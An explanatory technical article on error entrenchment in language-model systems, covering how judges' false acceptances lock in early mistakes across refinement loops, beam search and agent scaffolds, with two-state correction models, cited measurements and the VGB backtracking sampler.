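# Error entrenchment: when AI systems build on early mistakes that a judge has approved

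## How an approved mistake becomes a fixed premise

Error entrenchment occurs when an early mistake passes a check, later work builds on it, and correction becomes less and less likely. It arises in systems built around large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text one piece at a time based on the text in their input (their *context*). Many of these systems work in rounds, in which a model produces a draft, a reasoning step or a plan, and a judge decides whether it is good enough. If the judge approves, the system commits to the work, meaning it treats the work as settled, and moves on. The judge may be another model, the same model with a different instruction, a trained scorer, a test suite or a program that checks proofs.

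In an invented example, a company asks an AI system for its revenue per customer. The customer table has 1,200 rows, but 200 are duplicates, so the company has 1,000 customers. The system counts the rows and writes 1,200, and the judge approves the figure as plausible. Revenue is 60,000, so the system reports 50 per customer when the right answer is 60. Rechecking the division won't reveal the error, however often someone does it, because 60,000 divided by 1,200 is 50 and the check takes the count of 1,200 as given.

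Real analyses go wrong in similar places. *DAComp* (2025), a set of test tasks for data agents, includes a table with several "current" rows for one account. It also describes an agent that left out two required data sources while planning and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which invalidated everything that followed. In *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), models often failed to filter tables that list "male", "female" and "total" side by side, so they counted the same people twice.

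### The refinement loop

In a refinement loop a model drafts, receives criticism or a score, and revises. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave a version in which one model does all three jobs. From a task *x* the model writes a first draft *y*₀. It then reads the task and the latest draft and writes feedback. If the feedback meets a stopping condition, the loop returns the draft. Otherwise the model writes the next one:

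*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*p* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*₀ ‖ *fb*₀ ‖ … ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *fb*ₜ)

Here *M* is the model, *p* is the instruction to revise, *fb* is the feedback from each round, and ‖ joins texts end to end. Madaan and colleagues kept all the old drafts in the prompt so that the model could learn from its mistakes. This also gives the model every unnoticed mistake again at each later round.

This is the weakest form of commitment, because the customer table stays in the context with the draft and the model could recount it at any time. But what the model revises depends on the feedback. If the judge asks for a currency sign and a clearer sentence, the second draft will include both and leave the count at 1,200 customers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) surveyed the early research on such loops and identified feedback as the bottleneck. Even good feedback may not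 be enough. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a failed attempt in the context biases the next one towards similar errors, even when the failed attempt is labelled as wrong.

### Tree search with a scorer

A system can also use repeated sampling, making many independent attempts from scratch and judging each one only when it is complete. This spends as much effort on hopeless beginnings as on promising ones. Tree search tries to save that effort by scoring partial solutions.

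The simplest common form is beam search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a version in which the model writes *K* candidates for the first step, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps the best *b* and deletes the rest. The model then writes *K*/*b* continuations of each kept candidate, which brings the number back to *K*, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. With *K* = 64 and *b* = 8, one of the paper's settings, the system deletes 56 partial solutions at every step. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes beam search as returning the finished solution with the highest accumulated score.

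Yu and colleagues tested two kinds of scorer. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, and an outcome-supervised value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. To catch the mistake in the customer count, the process reward model would have to mark counting raw rows as incorrect, and the value model would have to have learned that solutions that begin that way tend to reach wrong answers.

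Suppose the model writes two possible first steps, "count the rows: 1,200" and "remove repeated accounts, then count: 1,000", and the system keeps only one. If the scorer rates the first higher, the system discards the second, and plain beam search cannot restore it. The remaining step may still be a viable prefix, meaning a partial solution from which a correct answer can be reached, since a later step could in principle remove the duplicates. Methods with backtracking, such as Monte Carlo tree search, can return to an earlier point and continue from there, but they use more compute.

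### Agents with plans, notes and checks

An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies tools, memory, plans and checks. Anthropic has described a scaffold for building web applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator and an evaluator then agree on a contract that defines "done" for each chunk of work, and the generator writes the code. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it against several criteria. If the application scores below the threshold on any criterion, the work goes back to the generator. The agents communicate through files.

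In this system, the AI commits to a decision by acting on it. The engineer who designed the scaffold kept technical detail out of the plan because he or she worried that an error there would cause more errors in later work. The evaluator was a weak safeguard in early runs because it identified real faults but approved the work anyway. It took several rounds of tuning to make its grades reasonable.

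An agent working on the customer question might save a "clean" file with 1,200 rows, write "customer count checked" in its notes, and add a test that expects 1,200. Long runs make this worse, because scaffolds either summarise the earlier conversation or start a fresh agent from a handover file. Either way, the figure is likely to be carried over, but the query that produced it may not be. If a later agent removes the duplicates and gets the correct count of 1,000, the test fails, and fixing the mistake now means changing the file, the note, the test and the report together.

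*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in 68 long data-analysis tasks built from real notebooks, with 2,225 requests in which later ones depend on earlier results. Accuracy across five models fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Errors specific to long runs made up 52% to 69% of failures. The largest class of these was the "Cascade Error", where the current step is correct in itself but uses a wrong result from an earlier one, as in the division by 1,200. Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, which Xu and colleagues interpret as less exploration and verification.

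They also tried clearing the agent's code environment once, partway through. Runs that were going badly improved slightly, but runs that were going well became much worse because the reset also destroyed good intermediate results. The reset left the conversation in place, so a wrong total in an earlier answer could remain.

### The judge's two errors

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a judge as a function that takes a problem and a solution and returns 1 or 0. A judge can make two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that it approves, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects.

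In a refinement loop, a false rejection usually leads to an extra round of revision, which may spoil a good draft, while a false acceptance can end the checking with the mistake still in place. In beam search the two errors tend to occur together, because a wrong path that ranks too high displaces a right one.

Models that grade mathematical answers are often more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such measurements, cites a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on the MATH-500 problem set. The share of approved work that is wrong also depends on the quality of the drafts. If half the drafts are wrong, this judge approves about 17 wrong drafts and 42 right ones in every hundred, so 29% of the approved work is wrong. If one draft in ten is wrong, the figure is about 4%. Hard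 tasks therefore produce far more false premises than easy ones, even with the same judge.

In an older and more extreme case, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems in *Self-Refine* was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Some judges err more by rejecting correct work than by accepting mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* also lists AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scorer with 2.0% false acceptances and 39.2% false rejections. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports that when 19 recent models wrote executable checks for agents' work, all of them rejected valid solutions at a higher rate (about 30% to 79%) than they accepted invalid ones (about 4% to 21%). The danger of entrenchment therefore varies a good deal with the kind of judge, and a strict judge reduces it but also discards good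 work.

Adding a second judge helps less than it would if judges erred independently, because their errors overlap. With independent errors, a second judge would cut a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% to about 11%. *Checking the Checkers* estimates that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Why this is more than compounding

Errors accumulate in any long task, with or without a judge. If each of seven steps succeeds 90% of the time, all seven succeed only 48% of the time. An early mistake can also do damage without anyone approving it. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the first 15% of each wrong answer and had models continue from there. Accuracy fell by as much as 27.5%, and adding words such as "wait" and "however" to prompt a rethink recovered at most 9.2%.

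A mistake becomes entrenched only if a judge wrongly accepts it and something then keeps the accepted work from being reopened. In a loop, the work may stay closed because later feedback addresses other matters. In tree search, it stays closed because the competing branch is gone. For an agent, the reason is often that later checks all use the wrong figure as an input.

The difference shows in how the chance of correction changes over time. If a mistake has a constant 20% chance of correction in each round, about 11% of such mistakes remain after ten rounds, and eventually none do. If the chance instead halves each round, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, about 65% of the mistakes survive however long the loop runs.

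Repeated checks still miss many errors of this kind. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited 580 failed runs of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that verifies its plans iteratively. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. In a similar error from the paper, merging two top-five rankings without specifying how to match the rows produced a tidy table of 25 rows. The audit counted final results, not the judge's individual verdicts, so 69.8% is not a rate of entrenchment, but it does show that finishing without a reported failure is weak evidence of a correct result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) distinguishes a root fault from the later mistakes it causes, and calls a failure silent when the run ends on a step that is itself correct.

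### Anchoring and path dependence

Researchers on this subject borrow two older ideas. The first is anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described how people's estimates stay too close to the value they start from. In one experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

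The starting value can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. This second experiment is more like the customer count example, since the anchor comes from the work itself. Neither experiment involved a judge approving the anchor.

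Path dependence comes from economics. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the term for sequences in which remote and partly accidental events shape the eventual outcome. Sun and colleagues present it as a theory of human thinking, but David's subject was technology and markets. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard and offices bought machines to suit them, which gave new typists more reason to learn the same layout. David attributed this lock-in to parts that must fit together, costs that fall as more people use a system, and investments that are hard to reverse. Parts that must fit together and investments that are hard to reverse have clear counterparts in an agent's files, where the count, the test and the report have to agree.

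The keyboard story is in dispute. Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence* that the economists Liebowitz and Margolis cited studies giving the rival Dvorak keyboard an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. They also argued that people with foresight will correct an inefficient outcome whenever the gains exceed the costs. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. The dispute is also relevant to AI agents. A single query would expose the duplicate customers, so the mistake is easy to fix, but only for someone who suspects it. Puffert similarly argues that the foresight needed to correct a market outcome is usually missing.

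### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical models can be used to predict when a loop should improve or decay, given assumed error rates for the model and the judge. The weak point is these assumed rates, which are hard to choose well when the loop uses pruning, because every deletion changes what the model can write next. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies this dependence between steps as the main technical obstacle to analysing beam search.

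Experiments with planted errors give the clearest evidence that an early mistake affects later work. Researchers put a known mistake into the context, run the model many times, and compare the results with attempts at the same problem without the mistake. For example, they could give the model the mistaken figure 1,200 in some runs and have it do the count itself in others. These experiments measure how much the mistake affects the results, but not how often a working system would make or approve it.

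Measuring the net effect requires comparing the complete loop, including the judge, with an alternative such as repeated sampling on an equal budget. Kamoi and colleagues found studies that made this comparison unfairly. Some started from needlessly weak first drafts, which made improvement easy, and others used the correct answers to generate feedback, which no deployed system could do. Even a fair comparison does not show whether a loss came from the judge, the old drafts in the context or poor revision.

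Logs of agents working on realistic tasks are the best source on timing, but it is much harder to infer cause from them. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful runs also contained errors, so finding a mistake in a failed run does not establish that it caused the failure. The rate of correction can also fall without any single mistake becoming harder to fix, because the easily spotted mistakes get fixed first and the stubborn ones remain. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues mark both a decisive error, the step that in hindsight determined the failure, and a later point of lock-in. They call the lock-in only "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they saw no recovery after it, which does not prove that none was possible.

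People or models that read logs may also blame a step that comes after the agent has already gone wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 failed runs and compared it with the steps that judges labeled. Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps, mostly early in the run, and edits only 6%. The judges put 31% of their labels on edits, where the agent was writing into the code a wrong idea it had already formed.

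## Theory of refinement loops: when another round helps and when it harms

A refinement loop can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. The simplest theory of these loops classifies answers only as right or wrong. In each round, the model turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *c* and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *e*. In its basic form, the theory includes no judge that can end the loop, so the model revises every answer in every round.

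### The two-state model

Suppose a share *a* of the answers is right before a round. Afterwards, the right answers are those that survived the revision plus those that the model repaired:

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The change in accuracy is therefore (1 − *a*)*c* − *ae*. The round helps if repairs outnumber breakages, which happens when

*c*/*e* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 1 when accuracy is 50%, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A model that is usually right has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix, so a loop that helps a weak model can harm a strong one even if *c* and *e* are the same for both. With *c* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.1, one round raises a weak model's accuracy from 60% to 66% but lowers a strong model's from 90% to 84%.

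If the loop keeps running, accuracy approaches the same level from both starting points. That level is *c*/(*c* + *e*), where repairs and breakages balance, and it is 75% in this example. Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − *c* − *e*, here 0.6, so accuracy goes from 60% to 66%, 69.6%, 71.8% and so on. Another round lowers accuracy whenever accuracy is above the long-run level.

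Several researchers have derived these equations. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the whole curve over many rounds. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) turns the threshold into a rule for whether to iterate at all. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same threshold independently and notes that the one-round formula is true by arithmetic for any set of answers, if *c* and *e* are counted from that same set. The theory can fail only when someone uses the measured rates to predict later rounds or new problems.

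### Measured rates of repair and damage

Liu and Meng measured both rates for seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of general reasoning questions. Only models that broke fewer than 0.5% of their right answers avoided a loss. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that got worse. Such a low limit makes sense for models that start out with high accuracy. A model that is 95% accurate and breaks 2% of its right answers has to repair 38% of its wrong ones to stay level.

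Liu and Meng also tried to lower *e* directly, with a prompt that made the model verify its answer first. For GPT-4o-mini, *e* fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. (A 2% breakage rate can remove at most two points a round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds.) The prompt made almost no difference to models already below the limit. It prevented damage but produced little improvement. Improving more would require a higher *c*, which Liu and Meng think probably has to come from training.

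*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) covered more models, but only for a single revision with no new information. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, drawn from 29 open-weight models and three tasks. The table shows four of these combinations, from GSM8K (school mathematics) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The break-even level, *c*/(*c* + *e*), is calculated from Zhang's counts.

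| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Repair rate *c* | Breakage rate *e* | Break-even level | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48% | 4% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 21% | 1% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started above the accuracy at which corrections and new errors would balance.

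These rates can change a lot with the prompt or the input. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to revise the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful instructions increased breakages more than repairs. Yang and colleagues found that the prompt "Are you sure?" made Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fall round after round towards a lower level.

Whether another round helps also depends on what the model is shown. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another model, Mistral, for 500 arithmetic problems. Llama repaired 32 answers and broke 114. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 and broke 10. In code repair, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, gave a model correct programs together with test output. The model broke 4 of 135 programs when the output came from the current program, and 34 when it was a failure report from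 an earlier, wrong version.

### A small bias over many rounds

The long-run chance that the answer is right depends on the ratio of *c* to *e*, and their absolute size affects only how quickly the loop approaches it. Suppose a model working on a hard problem repairs a wrong answer 2% of the time (*c*) and breaks a right one 1% of the time (*e*). Almost every round looks useless, but in the long run the answer is right two-thirds of the time. Starting from a wrong answer, the chance of being right is about 18% after ten rounds and 61% after eighty.

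Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, built a method on this idea. They run many long loops in parallel on one problem and take a majority vote. If each loop is right more than half the time, the vote will almost certainly be right with enough loops. The vote can succeed even when *e* is larger than *c*, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other and so split their votes.

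They tested it with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On nine of them, the model's majority vote over 128 separate attempts had been wrong. In each round of the loop, the model checked its current solution, wrote a short report with a verdict, and then wrote a new solution whatever the verdict. They ran 64 loops for each of the nine problems and took a majority vote over the answers from the last ten rounds.

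The method solved five of the nine problems. On a problem about a hexagon, the share of right answers rose from 18% to 80%. On one about a pentagon, the model had not been right once in 128 attempts, but after 80 rounds about 25% of its answers were right, which was enough to win the vote. On the four problems that stayed unsolved, the share of right answers never rose above about 6%. Across all the problems, average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% for 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% for 2025.

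The method takes more than 10,000 model calls per problem, since it runs 64 loops of 80 rounds with two calls in each round. Extra computing alone can't explain the hexagon result, because more independent attempts would leave the share of right answers at about 18%. The revisions themselves must have moved answers in the right direction. It is less clear how often that happens on other hard problems, because the evidence comes from one small model and nine problems, and on four of those the bias was too weak or pointed the wrong way.

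### A judge that ends the loop

Most working loops stop when a judge approves the answer. The following illustration uses invented rates to show what that changes. A model's first drafts are right 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and accepted answers leave the loop. The model revises the rest, with *c* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.1 as before, and the judge looks at them again. For 1,000 answers, the first three rounds go like this:

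| Round | Answers judged | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 540 | 120 | 18% |
| 2 | 340 | 124 | 61 | 33% |
| 3 | 155 | 49 | 30 | 38% |

The judge is equally accurate in every round, but a selection effect makes the answers it approves less likely to be right each time. In round one, it accepts most of the right answers, which leave the loop, so 280 of the 340 answers sent back for revision are wrong. Revision repairs some of them, but 202 of the 340 are wrong when the judge sees them again, compared with 400 of 1,000 in round one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong eventually levels off at about 39%.

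The 120 wrong answers accepted in round one are now permanent, because the repair rate *c* applies only to answers that the model revises, and it will never revise these again. Without the judge, each would have had a 30% chance of repair in the next round and another chance in each later round. If one of them is the count of 1,200 customers, the loop will not correct it, and later work will treat it as a fact. By the end, about 240 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and half of those errors date from the first round.

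Final accuracy is therefore 76%, almost the same as the 75% that the loop without a judge approaches. But the two are close only because the starting accuracy is 60%. With the judge, a right first draft ends up right 99% of the time and a wrong one only 41% of the time. If 90% of first drafts are right, the loop with the judge finishes at 94%. If only 30% are right, it finishes at 58%. The loop without a judge approaches 75% in both cases. So at these rates, adding a judge raises accuracy on easy tasks by preserving right answers, but lowers it on hard tasks because too many wrong answers are kept.

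Improving the judge would help more here than improving the reviser. If the judge accepted 10% of wrong answers instead of 30%, final accuracy would rise from 76% to 89%. Raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.5 would bring it only to 81%.

Some of Zhang's results fit this pattern. Zhang trained gates that check a model's first answer and either keep it or request a revision. Qwen2.5-7B started at 80.8% accuracy on BoolQ. Revising every answer lowered that to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B started at 56.1% on a causal reasoning task. Revising every answer raised that to 83.7%, but using the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory, and the gate made little difference for other combinations of model and task.

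Liu, Zheng and colleagues analysed a stricter design by Huang and Yang, in which the loop accepts a solution only after five approvals in a row. If a wrong solution is at least as likely to get five approvals in a row as to be repaired in a revision, a loop that starts from a wrong solution has at most an even chance of ending on a right one. The protection from requiring five approvals depends on how often the judge approves wrong solutions. If the judge approves a wrong solution 30% of the time and each check is independent, the solution will pass all five checks only 0.2% of the time. But on a hard problem a model may approve its own wrong solution 80% of the time, and the solution would then pass all five 33% of the time. Both figures would be higher if the checks tended to make the same errors.

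Huang and Yang's full design also gives up after ten rejections in a row. It solved two of the same nine AIME problems, while the loop that never stops solved five. Of those five, the full design gave up too early on two and accepted a wrong solution to another. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that giving up was the bigger problem in practice, so false acceptance explains only part of the gap.

### Whether the chances stay constant

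All of these calculations assume that *c* and *e* stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found some support for this assumption. They estimated the rates from a single round, used them to predict later rounds, and found that the predictions closely matched five actual rounds for a selection of eight models and eight datasets. For Llama3-8B, the rates stayed nearly constant, and accuracy reached the same level whether it started at 0%, 100% or something in between. However, their loop was a favourable case for constant rates, because the model saw only its latest answer and the prompt just asked the question again.

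The assumption of a constant *c* is less accurate when some errors are much harder to fix than others. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. Each round, it has a 60% chance of repairing each of 50 of them, but it can never repair the other 50. In the first round it repairs 30, so *c* appears to be 30%. In the second it repairs 12 of the remaining 70, or 17%, and in the third about 8%. Even if the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, the loop stalls with half the errors left, whereas a constant *c* of 30% would eventually remove them all.

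Gao and colleagues observed a drop of this kind. They started 150 runs from faulty programs, supplied up-to-date test output, and forced the model to keep revising. The first revision fixed 123 programs, or 82%. Their figures imply that the second fixed at most 4 of the other 27 and broke 22 to 26 that had been right. Accuracy fell to 67%. Estimating *c* from the first revision would have greatly overstated the benefit of the second.

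Other studies of program repair also found that the chance of recovery depends heavily on the task. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to ten repair attempts. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. The first repair produced 53% of the total improvement, but later repairs can also succeed. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved one problem on its fourth attempt and failed another on all five.

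One reason for the difference is that many wrong answers contain little worth keeping. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates that at most 16% of one model's failed solutions began correctly before their first false equation. Repairing the rest amounts to a new attempt at a problem that has just proved hard for the model. The model got 27.8% of all questions right on average, but the best repair method recovered only 18.5% of its failures on the training questions. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in how they set up a problem, which would lower *c* as *a* rises.

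The model also assumes that a wrong answer has the same chance of repair whether it is new or has survived five rounds. Reitich tested a version of this assumption by chaining two different operations and checking whether their separate rates predicted the combined result. Predictions based only on whether the intermediate answer was right were close on average, but were off by 13 percentage points for one group of tasks. The assumption fits longer loops less well, because a failed draft in the context makes similar errors more likely in the next one. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, about 38% of the runs that never recovered produced the same wrong program for ten attempts when the AI model saw only a critique, and about 49% did so when it saw the full history.

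Repetition like this also changes the calculation with the stopping judge. That calculation assumes every wrong answer has a fresh 30% chance of acceptance in each round. A test suite gives the same result on the same program every time, so it would keep rejecting a fault it had already caught, and fewer late acceptances would be wrong than the table shows. Errors it cannot detect would all pass the first time they were tested. The table better fits a model judge whose verdicts vary between readings, because an unchanged mistake gets another chance to pass in every round.

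## Theory of step-by-step generation: how small scoring errors grow and what backtracking can undo

In a refinement loop, the judge sees only complete answers, but a scorer can also guide a model as it writes by rating each possible next step. A bad rating affects everything the model writes afterwards. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) showed that even small scoring errors can badly distort a long answer if the model can only add steps. They also designed VGB, a method that sometimes deletes the latest step, and proved that under certain conditions it keeps the errors from building up.

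### The value of a partial answer

Suppose an answer has *H* steps. A step can be one token (a word or piece of a word) or something longer, such as a line of reasoning. A base model writes the steps in order, and a reward τ then grades the complete answer, in the simplest case with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The value of a partial answer *u* is the average reward of the complete answers that the base model would write from there:

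*V*(*u*) = E[τ(complete answer) | *u*]

With a right-or-wrong reward, a step's value is the chance that the base model will finish correctly from there. In the customer example, if the model finds the duplicates in one out of twenty continuations, the step "count the rows: 1,200" has a value of 0.05.

Step-by-step sampling uses these values to choose what comes next. After the partial answer *u*, the system adds step *s* with a probability proportional to

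π(*s* | *u*) × *V*(*u* + *s*)

where π is the base model's own probability of writing *s*. With exact values and a right-or-wrong reward, the system never enters a dead end. It also produces the right answers in the same proportions as the base model does. Rohatgi and colleagues take this mix of right answers as their target, because many uses call for variety as well as correctness.

Repeated sampling with a perfect check at the end would produce the same mix, but it can take far more model calls. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which the model writes random zeros and ones and only the string of all zeros is right. For 20 characters, repeated sampling needs about 21 million model calls on average, and a perfect check after every character reduces that to 40.

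In practice, nobody has the exact values. Developers usually let the base model write many complete answers, record the rewards, and train a scorer to predict the reward from a partial answer. The system then uses the scorer's estimate, *V̂*, in place of *V*.

### How a 10% error grows

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random. An answer is right if it contains no c. The letters a and b are equally good, so a correct sampler would pick each half the time. If the scorer overrates a partial answer by 10% when its last letter is a, and is otherwise exact, the sampler picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524.

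In an answer of 100 letters, this produces about 52.4 a's instead of 50. The number of a's varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5, so the shift is about half a standard deviation and would be hard to notice. In an answer of 10,000 letters, the sampler produces about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is now 50, so the shift is nearly five standard deviations, and the sampler's answers barely overlap with the correct distribution.

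Every score is within 10% of the truth, even at the end of the long answer. The damage accumulates because the sampler makes 10,000 slightly biased choices and never revisits any of them. The bias grows in proportion to *H* and the chance variation only in proportion to √*H*, so a longer answer always makes the problem worse.

All the answers in this example are still right, but their proportions are wrong. A scorer that is accurate but late can do more harm. In another of their examples, each step is a 0 or a 1, and the reward favours 1s so that a correct sampler would pick 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives the exact value of the partial answer as it stood one step earlier. Both options therefore get the same score, and the sampler picks between them at random, as if it had no scorer. One step later the score reflects the choice, but a forward-only sampler cannot go back and change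 it.

Real scorers could easily behave like this. A scorer might rate "count the rows" as highly as "remove repeated accounts, then count", and lower its rating only when a repeated account number appears in the next step.

### Beam search can fail with perfect scores

Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a case in which beam search deletes the best answers even though every score is exact. With *H* = 20, the base model writes 20 random zeros and ones. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten characters are all 0, and nothing otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always earns 1/512.

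Ten random characters are all 0 with probability 1/1,024, so starting with 0 has a value of 1/1,024. Starting with 1 has a value of 1/512. These values stay the same for the first ten characters, so every partial answer that starts with 1 outranks every one that starts with 0. At length ten, 512 strings start with 1. A beam search that keeps 512 or fewer strings has deleted every string that starts with 0 by then, so it ends with a reward of 1/512 when a reward of 1 was possible. The beam width needed to avoid this doubles with every two characters added to the problem.

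Step-by-step sampling with the same scores does much better. It chooses the first step in proportion to the values, so it starts with 0 a third of the time. When it does, it always earns the full reward, because any 1 in the second half would have a value of zero.

Beam search fails here because the value is an average over everything the base model might write next, whereas the search needs the best reward it could still reach. If the value were that best reward, keeping a single partial answer would be enough. But a scorer trained on the base model's own attempts learns the average. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search can beat sampling on some problems, so the example doesn't show how often beam search fails in practice. Yu and colleagues have measured such failures on mathematics problems, where the scorers also make errors.

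### A random walk that can step back

VGB treats writing as a walk on a tree. The empty answer is the root, each partial answer is a point, and adding a step leads to a point one level further from the root. From a partial answer *u*, VGB gives each possible move a weight:

- deleting the latest step has weight *V̂*(*u*)
- adding step *s* has weight π(*s* | *u*) × *V̂*(*u* + *s*)

It then picks a move at random in proportion to these weights. At the root it can only add a step, and at a complete answer it can only delete one. In the theoretical version, the walk also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted the method from a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for drawing random solutions to problems such as logical puzzles.

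In the letter example, VGB deletes an a slightly more often than a b. In the middle of an answer, the weights for adding a letter total 0.70, measured in units of the next partial answer's true value. The weight for stepping back is 0.733 after an a, because the scorer overrates that partial answer, and 0.667 after a b. VGB therefore steps back on 51.2% of its moves after an a and 48.8% after a b. The difference is larger with the late scorer. VGB then moves forward 59% of the time after a 1 but only 35% after a 0, because the next scores reflect that the 0 was a poor choice.

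These corrections are possible because the scores are inconsistent with each other. If every partial answer's score equalled the average score of its continuations, errors wouldn't grow with length and forward-only sampling would be safe. Training a scorer to predict rewards doesn't by itself make its scores consistent in this way.

The corrections cancel the errors exactly. Multiplying all the weights at *u* by the probability that the base model writes *u* gives the move from *u* to a longer answer *v* the weight π(*v*) × *V̂*(*v*), and the move back from *v* to *u* has the same weight. When a walk has equal weights in both directions, the long-run share of time it spends at each point is proportional to the total weight of that point's connections. A complete answer *y* has only one connection, with weight π(*y*) × *V̂*(*y*). If the final score is the exact reward, this weight is π(*y*)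 × τ(*y*), which is the target mix. The intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes, but not the proportions in which it visits complete answers.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem has two conditions. The score of every partial answer must be within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value,

1/(1 + ε) ≤ *V̂*(*u*)/*V*(*u*) ≤ 1 + ε,

and the score of every complete answer must be its exact reward. VGB then runs for a number of steps *T* that grows as

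*H*² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ),

ignoring constants and smaller factors. The walk ends on a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)*H*). If it does, the distribution of answers is within δ of the target in total variation, which means that no event's probability differs by more than δ.

The scoring error ε affects the bound on running time but not the final accuracy. A scorer that is wrong by a factor of two raises the bound on the number of steps by a factor of 16, but given enough steps, the method still produces answers in the right proportions.

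VGB needs many moves to produce a long answer. A walk that moves back about as often as forward needs roughly *H*² moves to cover *H* levels. Most runs also stop at an incomplete answer, so VGB has to run about *H* times, which brings the total to about *H*³. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 33,000 moves for 32 steps and a trillion for 10,000 steps. A known modification reduces the total to about *H*², but Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this type cannot go lower. If the steps are long pieces of text, each move also takes more samples when the base model rarely writes the needed step.

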